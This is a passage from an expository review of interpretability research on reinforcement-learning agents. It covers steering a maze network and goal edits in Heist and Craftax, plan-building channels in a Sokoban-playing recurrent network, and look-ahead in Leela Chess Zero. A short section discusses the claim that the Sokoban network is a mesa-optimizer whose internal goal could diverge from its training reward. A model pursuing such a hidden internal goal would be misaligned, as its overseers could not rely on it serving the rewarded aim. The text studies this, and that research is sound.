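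A high total in channel 73 corresponds to "right" whether the path leads to the cheese or to the corner, so the channel works almost like a command to move and represents neither the cheese nor a desire for it. The author hypothesizes that many components each push for a direction, some along the path to the cheese and some along the path to the corner, and that the final layers add up these pushes. If so, the network may have no single quantity for how much the cheese influences its moves, and an experimenter would have no single value to adjust. The w in the simple model would be a summary of dozens of separate pushes.

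### Edits that leave locations alone

To separate wanting the cheese from locating it, an experimenter would have to change how strongly the network pursues the cheese without disrupting its representation of the cheese's position. A probe should still read that position from the activations after the edit. The edit should have the same effect wherever the cheese is. Turning the edited quantity up should lengthen the network's detours for cheese, and turning it down should shorten them. The cheese vector fails the last two tests because it works only near one position and does almost nothing when added.

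The value head could provide another check. Hilton and colleagues found one case in which the CoinRun network misclassified a yellow-brown background shape as a coin, and its value estimate, V(s), rose from 95 to 98 percent for one step. Perceptual errors in a shared trunk can therefore affect V(s). If an edit to the maze network merely hides the cheese, V(s) should change much as it does when the cheese is removed from the maze. An edit that changes only how the cheese influences the policy need not have that effect.

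A University of Cape Town master's thesis, summarised in *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target*, comes fairly close to such an edit. The agent plays Heist, a Procgen game in which it must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. The experimenter built a cross-shaped maze without locks, put one of the four objects in each arm, and varied their positions between trials. The agent went for the blue key first 93 percent of the time.

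The experimenter then added the same number to every activation in one layer. With an offset of +4.8 in the last of the five convolutional layers, the agent went for the green key 94 percent of the time. With −5.8, it went for the red key in 52 percent of trials. A uniform offset does not mark any particular place in the maze, and the agent still reached the green key wherever it was, so a false belief about a key's location cannot explain the switch.

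The agent may instead have had a false belief about how far it had got in the game. Activations in this network are strongly negative early in a game and rise as the agent collects things. In one channel, the average went from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode. Raising all activations may therefore imitate a later stage, in which the blue key is already gone and the green key is next. The agent's goals would then be the same as before. The thesis author gives this explanation for the positive offsets, but is unsure why negative ones favour the red key and cautions that the edit may not work through the mechanism the network normally uses to choose a target. The results also come mostly from one version of one small network.

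*Searching for Goals* changed weights instead of activations. The agent, a transformer with about 5 million parameters, plays Craftax, a two-dimensional Minecraft-style survival game. Probes on the agent's activations could predict which of several goals it might be pursuing, but probes on the raw observation did equally well, and steering with the probes' vectors failed. The experimenter therefore trained copies of the agent further on altered rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows, while penalising large changes to the weights. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the most altered weights into the original agent was enough to make it do as well on the new reward as the retrained copy.

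A change this small is unlikely to have rebuilt the agent's perception of the game, and the experimenter suggests that the copied weights may set how attractive different actions are with respect to different goals. In that case, the weights would store the w of the simple model. But the copying may just as well have strengthened reflexes, such as hitting any cow that comes within reach, and the experimenter calls the results inconclusive on this point. To also rule out a change in perception, one would have to show that the altered agent still represents cows, and everything else around it, as it did before.

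## Plans and a value-like quantity in a network that plays Sokoban

None of the maze experiments found a quantity that ranks one course of action above another. Researchers have looked for one in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game that requires planning ahead. They found that the network represents plans many moves long and drops some before acting. One group has traced much of this computation to individual weights and argues that the activations that encode a plan also measure how good it is.

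### The game and the network

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small warehouse. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Even pushing a box onto a target can be a mistake if it then blocks another box.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network and released a large collection of computer-generated levels, each with four boxes and four targets on a 10×10 grid. The levels come in three sets, called unfiltered, medium and hard. The medium and hard sets contain only levels that an already trained agent had failed to solve.

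The network is called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. An LSTM is a network with a memory that carries activations from one time step to the next. A ConvLSTM keeps this memory in channels laid out like the board, so each position in a channel corresponds to a square. Most later work examines DRC(3,3), which stacks three ConvLSTM layers and runs the stack three times, called ticks, before each move. The network therefore has nine sequential layers of computation per move, and its memory after the last tick carries over to the next move.

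Each layer has 32 channels and mostly combines information from neighbouring squares, so a signal that has to follow a path advances about one square per layer. The network needs several ticks to work out a long path. After the last tick, a small output network turns the final layer's activations into action probabilities and a value estimate, V(s). The policy and the critic share a trunk, as they do in the maze network.

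The training is model-free, which means the network is not given a program for predicting what happens after a move, and nothing in the training explicitly requires it to plan. Guez and colleagues used a standard actor-critic algorithm, which does not use V(s) to choose moves. In the later studies by Taufeeque and colleagues, the agent earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it puts on a target. It loses 1 point for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step (Guez and colleagues list a step cost of 0.01). The discount factor is 0.97.

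### More puzzles solved with extra time

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, regardless of what happened inside the network. They expected a planner to cope with unfamiliar puzzles, learn from fairly little data, and do better with more time to think. Their agent solved 99 percent of unfiltered levels it had not seen in training. Although it had trained on levels with four boxes, its performance dropped by only 3.5 percent on levels with seven.

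Researchers tested the effect of thinking time by replacing the agent's first moves with a null action, which leaves the board unchanged while the network keeps computing. With up to ten of these thinking steps, DRC networks solved about 5 percent more of the medium levels. A network with ordinary LSTM layers, which lack the DRC's board-like layout, did not improve.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC(3,3) network, with 1.29 million parameters, and found a similar gain. Six thinking steps let it solve an extra 4.7 percent of levels. The extra time helped most on levels with long solutions and also made the agent less greedy. Without thinking steps, the agent put its first box on a target about four steps too early in the levels that it solved only with them.

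The agent sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box, even though each step reduces its reward. Most loops start within the first five moves, and giving the network six thinking steps removed about three quarters of these early loops. When the researchers replaced loops with the same number of null actions, the agent went on to make the same moves as before for at least 30 steps in at least 60 percent of levels. The loops seem to serve mainly to give the network more time to compute.

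These results fit a planner, but extra computation could also help a network that relies on elaborate rules of thumb. A few forced pauses might help only by preventing a hasty first push. That can't be the whole explanation, since the agent's first box takes more than six moves on average to reach a target anyway. Still, Taufeeque and colleagues could not exclude rules of thumb that take several steps to compute.

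### Reading the plan and changing it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan itself. By their definition, an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They trained another DRC(3,3) agent and used linear probes to look for two facts about every square of the board:

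- whether the agent will step onto the square again, and from which direction
- whether the agent will push a box off the square again, and in which direction

Both facts depend on what the agent does later, so the current image doesn't contain them. Each probe took the 32 activations at a single square as input and predicted up, down, left, right or never. In all three layers, these probes did far better than probes given the raw observation. Adding the activations from neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the network appears to store each square's part of the plan at that square. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

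They also gave the agent five thinking steps and ran the probes at each of the 15 ticks. The decoded plan matched the agent's later behaviour increasingly well as the ticks went on. Because the probes predict what the agent will eventually do, this shows that the plan settles, but the settled plan may not be good. However, during training, the agent began to benefit from thinking steps at about the time probes could first read plans from its activations.

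To test whether the plan affects behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. In half of the levels the two routes were for the agent's own walk, and in the other half for a box. If g is the vector of activations at a square and w is a probe's vector for one of the five answers, the edit is simply

g′ = g + w.

The researchers added the vector for "never" on the short route and the vector for the right direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with random vectors of similar size. The table gives the success rates in percent.

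| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random vectors worked surprisingly often, though the rate varied greatly from one set to another. The probes' vectors worked much better in every layer.

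Taufeeque and colleagues ran similar tests in 2024 on ordinary levels, where the agent's attention is divided among several boxes. They changed the activations by the smallest amount that would make a probe predict a chosen outcome, then checked whether that outcome followed. The table below gives the probes' accuracy as an F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most cases and raises few false alarms. The last column counts a success if any of the alternative outcomes worked. The researchers added it because the agent would not make a push that plainly ruined the level, however they changed its activations.

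| What the probe predicts | F1 score (%) | Average success of edits (%) | Best-case success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box's moves | 86.4 | 43.7 | 77.8 |
| Direction of the agent's moves | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The two studies seem to disagree about the agent's own moves, which Bush and colleagues could redirect more than 90 percent of the time, probably because the levels differed. In the specially built levels, only the agent's route was undecided. On an ordinary level, the plan for the boxes largely determines where the agent must stand, so an edit to the agent's path can conflict with that plan. Taufeeque and colleagues could also commit the agent to either of two equally good paths in a simple level with one box beside its target.

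The last row of the table is the closest match to the cheese channels in the maze network, because it concerns the place the agent is about to aim for. The probe decoded this information only moderately well, and editing it had little effect. The network seems to choose its moves mainly based on routes for boxes, with targets mattering as the places where those routes end.

In another test, researchers edited the network's plan in an almost empty level so that a box would take a roundabout route, and maintained the edit for the first four moves. The agent followed that route during those moves, then switched to one with fewer turns. The plan guides the agent's moves, but the network can replace it with a better one, so something other than the plan must be directing the agent toward a solution.

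Taufeeque and colleagues considered their probe experiments conclusive evidence of a plan that causes behaviour, but very little evidence of search, by which they meant comparing several plans and picking the best. The probes found no sign of several complete plans at once, or of anything that would decide between them, such as their values. The researchers still thought it very likely that the network searches, mainly because of how it uses extra time. Bush and colleagues did see signs of evaluation in examples where the decoded plan first sent a box along a blocked route and then changed to a longer one that worked. But these were individual examples, and they didn't show how the network recognised a bad route.

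### Channels that hold the plan

In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for that mechanism in the weights of the 2024 network. They first inspected all 96 channels in its three layers and labelled most of them by hand.

Of the network's 96 channels, 59 are called path channels. Twenty of these are box channels, each of which stands for one direction and is active on the squares where a box will be when the agent pushes it that way. If a box has to go down two squares and then right one, a "down" channel will be active on the box's square and the square below it, and a "right" channel on the square below that. Another ten path channels do the same for the agent's steps, and 29 combine several directions. Of the remaining 37 channels, eight mainly mark the targets, eight carry the next action, and 21 have no clear meaning.

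Some path channels represent roughly the next ten moves, and others represent moves about ten to fifty steps ahead. The network needs both when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. If the first box will go right and the second one down, the short-term "right" channel is active on that square from the start, while a long-term "down" channel stores the later push. Once the first box has passed, the "down" signal moves into the short-term channels.

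To check that the plan is stored in these channels, the researchers removed the memory from one group of channels at a time. At each step, they replaced the group's activations with those the network produces from only the previous observation and an empty memory. This removes information built up over several steps but keeps anything the network can compute in one.

| Channels without memory | Number of channels | Fall in solve rate (%) |
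|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6 |
| Random selection of path channels | 37 | 41.3 |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5 |

The random selection shows that the number of channels doesn't explain the difference. Path channels carry most of the information the network keeps from step to step. The other channels carry some too, and the researchers suspect that some unlabelled channels help on difficult levels.

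They also edited the channels to change the agent's next action, and compared the results with those from edits based on the 2024 probes.

| What the researchers edited | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, whole board | 99.7 |
| Next-action channels, agent's square | 98.9 |
| Box and agent path channels | 88.1 |
| Box path channels | 86.3 |
| Agent path channels | 53.2 |
| Box probe | 82.5 |
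| Agent probe | 20.7 |

The top two rows are the least informative because these channels sit just before the output and work almost like a command to move. For the agent's own moves, editing the labelled channels works far better than using a probe, but for boxes the advantage is less than four percentage points and the margins of error overlap. The 2024 paper gives a lower best-case figure for the box probe, 77.8 percent. The channels are useful mainly because researchers can follow the weights between them to see how the network forms its plan.

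### How the network builds a path

The first layers that process the image start the plan. They activate a few squares leading away from each box or agent they detect, and a few leading towards each target. The network then extends these fragments forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. Since a fragment grows by about one square per layer, working from both ends takes roughly half as long as working from one.

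Small sets of weights, which the researchers call plan extension kernels, extend the planned paths. One kind continues a path in a straight line. For example, if "down" is active on a square, it activates "down" on the square below. Another kind makes a path turn by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. The straight kernels are stronger, so a path turns mainly when it can't continue straight. Other weights add negative activation at walls and targets, which stops paths from running through them. The researchers regard these kernels as a learned model of the game because the kernels encode where a box can go next.

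The same kernels also undo paths that reach a dead end. In one 20×20 level, a path growing backwards from the target reaches a junction where it can continue straight or turn. It continues straight at first because the kernels for that direction are stronger, but that branch hits a wall. The wall produces a strong negative activation, which the kernels that built the branch carry back, square by square, to the junction. This weakens the straight option, so the path turns instead, and the new branch meets the path coming from the box.

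When the researchers forced the activations at that wall to be positive, the branch persisted and the network planned a route straight through the wall. They repeated this kind of edit in cases, drawn from 512 levels, where a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative square. The edit prevented the weakening in 85.1 percent of cases for long-term channels and 48.9 percent for short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to negative activations having other uses in the short-term channels, including choosing between competing directions.

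### Two equally good paths

That choice is easiest to see in a level where the target lies diagonally below and to the right of a box. The agent can push the box down and then right, or right and then down, and both routes are equally long. During the first step, both routes appear in the box channels, and the activations for "down" and "right" are about equal on the box's square. Over the next two steps, the kernels extend both routes in the channels.

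Meanwhile, the two directions suppress each other. The weights between the short-term box channels subtract each direction's activation from the others on the same square, while each direction reinforces itself. This winner-takes-all arrangement turns a small lead into a clear decision. In an invented example, "down" starts at 0.52 and "right" at 0.50, and in every round each becomes 1.5 times itself minus half of the other. They reach 0.53 and 0.49 after one round and 0.83 and 0.19 after five, and "right" falls below zero in the sixth. The real network also squashes its activations into a bounded range.

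By the end of the second step, "down" dominates on the box's square and the other route fades. This happens because the self-reinforcing weights for "down" are slightly larger, regardless of which route is better. When the researchers set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active. Long-term channels take no part in this competition, so a push needed now doesn't suppress one planned for later.

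Four other networks trained from different random starting points also developed path channels and straight extension kernels, and most showed the winner-takes-all pattern. The main network had this pattern after about 19 million of its 2 billion training steps.

### Whether the activations measure value

Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the path activations work like a value function. A stronger activation helps a path persist, and a negative activation spreads along the path and removes it. The paper's original title included the term "value function", but the later title omits it. Since each activation belongs to a square and a direction, the closest textbook quantity is Q(s,a), the expected return from taking action a in state s.

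A real Q function would depend on how long a path is. Suppose a level has one box left, and the agent can bring it to the target in either 7 or 13 moves. Finishing pays 11 points, 1 for the box and 10 for the level. With the step cost and the discount factor of 0.97, the expected return is

- short path: 11 × 0.97⁶ − 0.1 × (1 + 0.97 + … + 0.97⁶) ≈ 8.5
- long path: 11 × 0.97¹² − 0.1 × (1 + 0.97 + … + 0.97¹²) ≈ 6.5

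An agent that compared these values would take the short path every time.

The researchers built almost exactly this choice, with one path of 7 squares and another of 13. They set the network's starting activations so that it had already planned all but the last two squares of each path. The network chose the long path. Both plans reached the target, but the long path's activation was higher there because its last stretch used the strong straight kernels. When the researchers left three squares unplanned on the long path and two on the short one, the network chose the short path.

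In normal play, the network starts without such half-finished plans. It then usually chooses shorter paths because they need fewer rounds to connect, so its preference for short paths comes from how fast plans grow. The researchers acknowledge that the path activations do not capture the length of a plan at all, although the training reward subtracts 0.1 for each step.

Path activations fade as a plan gets longer, but too steeply for discounting to explain. With a discount factor of 0.97, a reward 15 steps away keeps 63 percent of its value, whereas on a very large board the plan can't grow beyond 10 to 15 squares. The researchers attribute this to the small boards used in training, which never required longer connections. Multiplying the weights that maintain the network's memory by 1.2 lets plans extend further, and the network then solves some much larger levels that it had failed.

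The activations clearly respond to whether a path is possible. They are lower for a route that ends at a wall than for one that reaches a target, and to that extent the network does weed out bad plans based on where they lead. It also seems to account for some pushes that would make a level unsolvable, since the 2024 edits could not force the agent to make the obvious ones. Beyond that, the size of an activation depends on things unrelated to reward, such as how straight the path is and which direction has the larger weights.

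The activations also relate to one box at a time, whereas Q(s,a) depends on the whole board and should fall if a good route for one box blocks another. The researchers found no unified representation of the board's state that could support such an evaluation, and they can't yet explain how the network decides when to switch between boxes. They have also seen the network change plans after an irrelevant change to the level, such as a slightly different obstacle.

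The path activations may be closer to the corridor mouse's preferences, which training raised for actions that turned out well. Both rank options without estimating how much reward each would bring. The path activations are far more sophisticated, because the network recomputes them for every new level and revises them along the way.

A value representation has to encode how good something is and, on De Font Reaulx's account, regulate motivation in proportion to its size. The path activations fit the second requirement well, since interventions confirm that their size determines which plan the network carries out. But they encode little about how good a path is beyond whether it works, so "strength of commitment to a path" describes the evidence better than "value".

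Sokoban is not a very good test of whether the activations represent value, because every target gives the same reward. One could train the network on a version in which red targets give 1 point and blue targets give 5, with a box that can reach either. If activations became stronger along the path to the blue target than along the path to the red one, even when the red one was closer, and if this gap grew with the difference in reward, there would be much stronger evidence that the activations represent value.

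### What the value head seems to read

The network's value head estimates the return, written V(s). In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes to predict that estimate from the trunk. A probe given every square of the board explained 97.7 to 99.7 percent of the variation in V(s), depending on the layer. A probe given only each channel's average over the board explained 95.2 to 99.5 percent. Probes limited to a single square explained 41.0 to 79.2 percent, and their predictions showed no sign of separate values for different plans.

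An average over the board can't show where a channel is active, but it shows roughly how many squares the channel is active on. The researchers therefore suggested that the probes indirectly count the squares the agent still has to step on, a number that almost fully determines the value. In 2025, the team extended this idea to the value head, which they think probably counts active squares in the path channels.

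If so, the critic would be estimating value from a plan that the policy uses, not determining which plan the policy prefers. The conjecture would also explain how V(s) can include the penalty for each step when the choice of path doesn't depend on it. A longer plan fills more squares, and the value head could subtract an amount for each one. So far the support comes mainly from probes, which can't show that the value head uses the number of filled squares. One could test this by editing the path channels to lengthen a plan and checking whether V(s) falls by the right amount.

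### The mesa-optimizer claim

Taufeeque and colleagues also claim to have found a mesa-optimizer, a term Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. Such systems worry AI safety researchers because their goals could differ from the ones their designers rewarded. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, no examples existed when the term was introduced, and it remains unclear whether modern AI agents that appear to reason are optimising a goal internally. They present the Sokoban network as a definite case, citing its planning process and learned value function. They consider the gap between that function and the training reward harmless.

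The planning half of the claim is well supported. The network works out routes it hasn't taken yet, abandons some that fail, chooses between others, and acts on the result. Researchers have interfered with each of these steps and mostly seen the effects they predicted. This goes well beyond the evidence from the maze network, where researchers showed that the network uses the cheese's position but not how it turns that position into a route.

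Whether the network has a goal depends on how much a goal requires. A simple route finder can explore outwards from a starting point and stop at the first path that reaches its destination. It has to detect the destination, but it doesn't need to score different outcomes. The Sokoban network resembles this kind of search, except that it works from both ends and favours straight paths. If a goal is just a condition that the search tries to bring about, the network has the goal of connecting each box to a target. The channels that mark targets and the weights that grow paths backwards from them together represent this goal.

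The case for calling the network an optimizer is weaker if an optimizer must rank outcomes by how good they are. In its 2024 paper, the team described search as evaluating many plans by their predicted outcomes and picking the best. In the two-path experiment, the network had a complete plan with a higher return but discarded it. In ordinary levels, it behaves as if it were minimizing path length only because the shortest path is usually the first to be finished.

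## Look-ahead in a chess network

The Sokoban network builds its plans over many steps and stores them in memory. The network inside the chess engine Leela Chess Zero has no memory and must choose each move in a single pass, even though how good the move is depends on the opponent's reply. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether it still takes later moves into account. They found that in difficult positions its choice depends heavily on information about the move it would make on its next turn.

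### How Leela works

Leela is an open-source chess engine modelled on AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report in *Chessformer* that versions with a newer network design have beaten Stockfish, the perennial champion chess engine, in tournaments. Leela normally combines its network with a tree search, which explores possible continuations of the game. Jenner and colleagues switched the search off and studied the network alone. A bot running a slightly smaller Leela policy network without search reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, which is below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

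Leela's network is a transformer, like most language models, but its tokens are the 64 squares of the board rather than pieces of text. Each square has 768 activations, which the network updates in 15 layers. In every layer, 24 attention heads (unrelated to the policy and value heads) carry information between squares. Each attention head computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, one for each ordered pair of squares, and each weight sets how much information one square receives from the other.

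These 15 layers are the trunk. The policy head scores a move using only the final activations on the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on, called the target square. The value head combines the activations on all 64 squares into probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe the training. The engine plays games against itself, and a tree search explores each position before the engine moves. At every position s in the tree, the search follows the move a with the highest score

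Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √N / (1 + N(s,a)).

P(s,a) is the policy head's probability for move a from position s, N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried that move, and N is the total number of tries across all moves from s. Q(s,a) is the average of the value head's estimates (win probability minus loss probability) over the positions reached through the move. The factor c sets how much weight P(s,a) gets.

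Suppose c is 2 and N is 100. A move with P = 0.6, Q = 0.1 and 80 tries scores 0.25. A second move with P = 0.05, Q = 0.3 and 4 tries scores 0.50, so the search tries it next, although the policy head gave it a low probability. If that move gets 600 of 800 tries, the policy head's training target for it is 75 percent. The value head learns to predict the game's result.

The critic therefore shapes the policy by influencing what the search finds, which the policy learns to imitate, rather than through prediction errors as in PPO. The version that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from games an earlier network had played, so the value estimates that shaped its policy came from that earlier network. Strictly speaking, it was trained to imitate recorded search results, not in an online reinforcement-learning loop. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) makes the same point about a later Leela network.

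### A knight sacrifice

Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the player who starts a sequence makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. In one of their puzzles, White can win only by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to capture the knight with a pawn. The capture takes the pawn off the h-file, the column at the right edge of the board, so White can checkmate by moving a rook from d4 to h4. Without the rook move, White would have lost a knight for nothing.

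The team started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move and a known best line of at least three moves. To find positions where simple rules of thumb would fail, they used a much weaker Leela network with 390,000 parameters and dropped every puzzle in which it gave any of the player's correct moves a probability above 10 percent. They kept only puzzles in which the strong network gave each of those moves at least 50 percent. The weak network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50 percent, so that the reply was fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

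The full network also receives the seven previous positions of a game. The researchers fine-tuned it to play equally well without the earlier positions, so that they could alter a board without inventing a history for it.

### Tracing the third move

For activation patching, the team needed a second version of each puzzle in which a small change ruins the solution. They generated candidates by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept changes that lowered the strong network's probability for the correct move below 10 percent but hardly affected the weak network. In the knight puzzle, the change was on h6, which is on the rook's path up the h-file, so a piece there would block the mate.

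The researchers then patched activations from the altered puzzle into the original, one square and one layer at a time, and measured the effect on the log odds of the correct move, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. A fall of 1.88 lowers a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent.

In the knight puzzle, patching h6 had the largest effect in the early layers, as expected, since only that square differed in the input. In the middle layers, the most important square was h4, where the rook would land two moves later. In the late layers it was g6, which the policy head needs to score the knight move. The same sequence appeared on average across all the puzzles. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds by 1.88. Patching the most influential square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves, lowered them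 by only 0.55 on average.

Information about h4 must reach g6. When the team patched the attention heads one at a time, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8 percent of puzzles, its largest weight was the one that carries information from the third move's target to the first move's target. Setting that single weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles, enough to reduce a 50 percent probability to 18 percent, though the effect was smaller in most puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had much less effect. The network has about 1.5 million attention weights, so the effect of this one is very specific.

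Other attention heads follow the movement of a particular piece. The team found 22 whose weights connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the network uses the rook heads to work out what a rook on h4 would attack, blocking information from h4 in those heads should worsen its choice of move. The team tested this in puzzles whose lines continue beyond the third move, keeping only the connection back to the square the piece came from. In 60 percent of those puzzles, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Cutting the heads for other pieces, or the flow out of a random square, made little difference.

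The researchers also trained a probe to find the third move's target square. If t is the first move's target and h_y is the vector of activations on square y, the probe gives each square the score

(U h_y) · (V h_t) + c,

where the matrices U and V and the constant c come from training. The formula resembles the way an attention head computes its weights, and L12H12 inspired it. On puzzles it had not seen, the probe picked the right square 92 percent of the time after layer 12, compared with 15 percent for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

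All these mechanisms lie in the trunk. In the final version of the paper, Jenner and colleagues report that their results also hold for the network's value estimates, probably because the policy and value heads share the trunk. The look-ahead is part of the policy only in the sense that this shared trunk is part of it.

### How far ahead, and in which positions

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth turns. Patching the fifth move's target square had a noticeable effect in most types of position. The effect was small for the seventh move, and a probe did only slightly better than one on an untrained network, so seven moves seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead. Probes could also read the opponent's moves from the activations, but patching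 the target squares of those moves had no significant effect of its own.

The results depend strongly on the type of position. Cruz sorted puzzles by which moves land on the same square. A later move matters most if the opponent has just captured on the square the player moved to and the player then moves elsewhere, as in the knight puzzle. It matters less if all three moves land on different squares, and least if the player recaptures on the square the opponent has just moved to. L12H12 is most active in lines that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer, L12H17, plays a larger part in lines that don't.

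L12H12 responds to the sacrifice pattern whether it occurs in moves one to three or moves three to five. In some puzzles it carries information directly from the fifth move's target square to the first move's target square. This suggests that the network reuses one mechanism at different look-ahead depths rather than learning a separate one for each.

Jenner and colleagues had tested only one line per puzzle, so they could not tell whether the network compares alternatives. Cruz searched more than 4 million puzzles for positions where the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 percent and predicted the rest of both lines with fairly high confidence. Only 609 positions qualified. Patching the third move of one line often made the first move of the other line more likely.

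This is good evidence that the network represents both continuations, but weaker evidence that it compares how good they are. Each continuation might only add support to its own first move. Softmax makes the probabilities of all moves add up to 1, so weakening one of two favoured moves would strengthen the other even without a comparison. Cruz also found that L12H12 appears to handle the two lines independently.

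### Whether the choice of puzzles limits the conclusion

Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles the network solves because these have a single correct line to look for. When the network fails, it may be following any of many wrong lines. The final set is only 2.5 percent of the original puzzles, and it can't be used to estimate how often look-ahead matters in ordinary play. The probe's 92 percent accuracy was also measured only in positions where the best line is nearly forced and the network is known to find the third move once it gets there.

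The filter also favours sacrifices. In 83 percent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 percent of the original set, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The effects are much weaker in the remaining 17 percent, where removing L12H12's single weight has less effect than removing all its other weights.

The result could also come from testing only puzzles the network solved, where it may have happened to represent the right line. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests on 8,648 puzzles where a middle layer favours the correct move but the final output does not. The third move's target square was again unusually important, and removing the single weight in L12H12 again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of cases. Probes reached up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent on solved puzzles.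 The evidence therefore doesn't depend on the network giving the right answer. However, a middle layer still favours the correct move in all these puzzles, and 87.3 percent of them involve sacrifices, so they hardly widen the range of positions tested.

No selection of puzzles could settle how general the look-ahead is. The network may have learned a stock of patterns several moves long, such as a knight sacrifice that opens a file for a rook. Recognising that pattern requires checking that a rook can reach h4 and that nothing blocks the file, so activations on h4 would matter even then. The piece-movement heads and the reuse of L12H12 at different depths suggest something more general than a list of memorised positions. But when Cruz built some fairly simple positions with two different ways to force mate on the second turn, a situation missing from the puzzle database, the network sometimes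 chose neither. Cruz leaves open whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns, though in both cases information about a later move influences the present one.

### Finding a win and favouring it

In the knight puzzle, look-ahead gives the network the information that a rook on h4 would be checkmate. To choose the knight move, the network must also use that information to raise the move's probability. Some mechanism in the network must favour the first moves of lines that end in White's victory, but the experiments do not isolate it.

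The same look-ahead could serve a different aim. A network trained to lose at chess would also need to detect the rook mate to avoid the knight move. Monroe and colleagues trained networks with the same basic design as Leela's to predict the moves of human players with a given rating, and the largest matched 57.1 percent of them. To imitate a weak player, such a network should often predict a blunder. It might use look-ahead to identify wins that a strong player would find and a weak one would miss, but its training would not reward it for favouring the winning move.

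Cruz provides some evidence that Leela can recognise a win without choosing it. In some positions where the network prefers another move, the attention head L12H12 still mainly connects the squares of a mating line. This shows that part of the mechanism for finding wins can operate without determining the move, though an attention weight doesn't prove that the network has recognised the line as a win.

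The equivalent problem in the maze was to separate the cheese's location from how strongly it influenced the network's moves. For Leela, an experimenter would need an edit that makes the network avoid forced mates while a probe can still read the mating line from its activations. If one small edit did this in many kinds of position, the edited state would be a good candidate for what makes the network favour winning moves. If rook mates, queen mates and every other pattern each needed a separate edit, the preference for winning would probably be spread through the same weights that recognise the patterns.

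## Evaluation and move choice in chess networks

A chess network may represent how good a position is and use this to favour winning moves. The value head computes such an evaluation, but the policy does not necessarily use it.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes an early search for such an evaluation. AlphaZero never saw a human game in training, so it could not have copied human ideas. Its trunk has 20 layers with 16,384 activations each. Its value head outputs one number from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win).

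The team defined a concept as any function that turns a chess position into a number. Many of their concepts came from Stockfish 8, an older version of the chess engine that evaluated positions with a hand-written formula. The formula has separate terms for material (the pieces each side has left), king safety, threats, mobility and so on. They wrote another 116 concepts themselves, including forks and pins.

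They then trained linear probes for each concept, at every layer and at many stages of AlphaZero's training, on up to 100,000 positions from human games. They scored most probes by r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average. As controls, they trained probes on the raw board and probes to predict random numbers.

Many concepts were easier to decode from the trunk than from the board. For Stockfish's total score, its overall evaluation of which side stands better, r² exceeded 0.75 after ten layers in networks trained for at least 64,000 of the full million steps. Probes for whether the opponent threatens immediate checkmate kept improving with depth throughout the network, and the team concluded that the network looks at least one move ahead. Jenner and colleagues tested Leela for look-ahead three years later. Probes for threats and material imbalance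 worked best in early layers and much worse in later ones, perhaps because the network uses this information in further calculations and then discards it.

Stockfish's total score was barely decodable during the first 16,000 training steps. Decoding began to improve for many concepts at around 32,000 steps, and levelled off for the total score at about 128,000. A second training run produced much the same pattern.

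McGrath and colleagues also tried to explain the value head's output v from human concepts. They fitted the formula

v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b),

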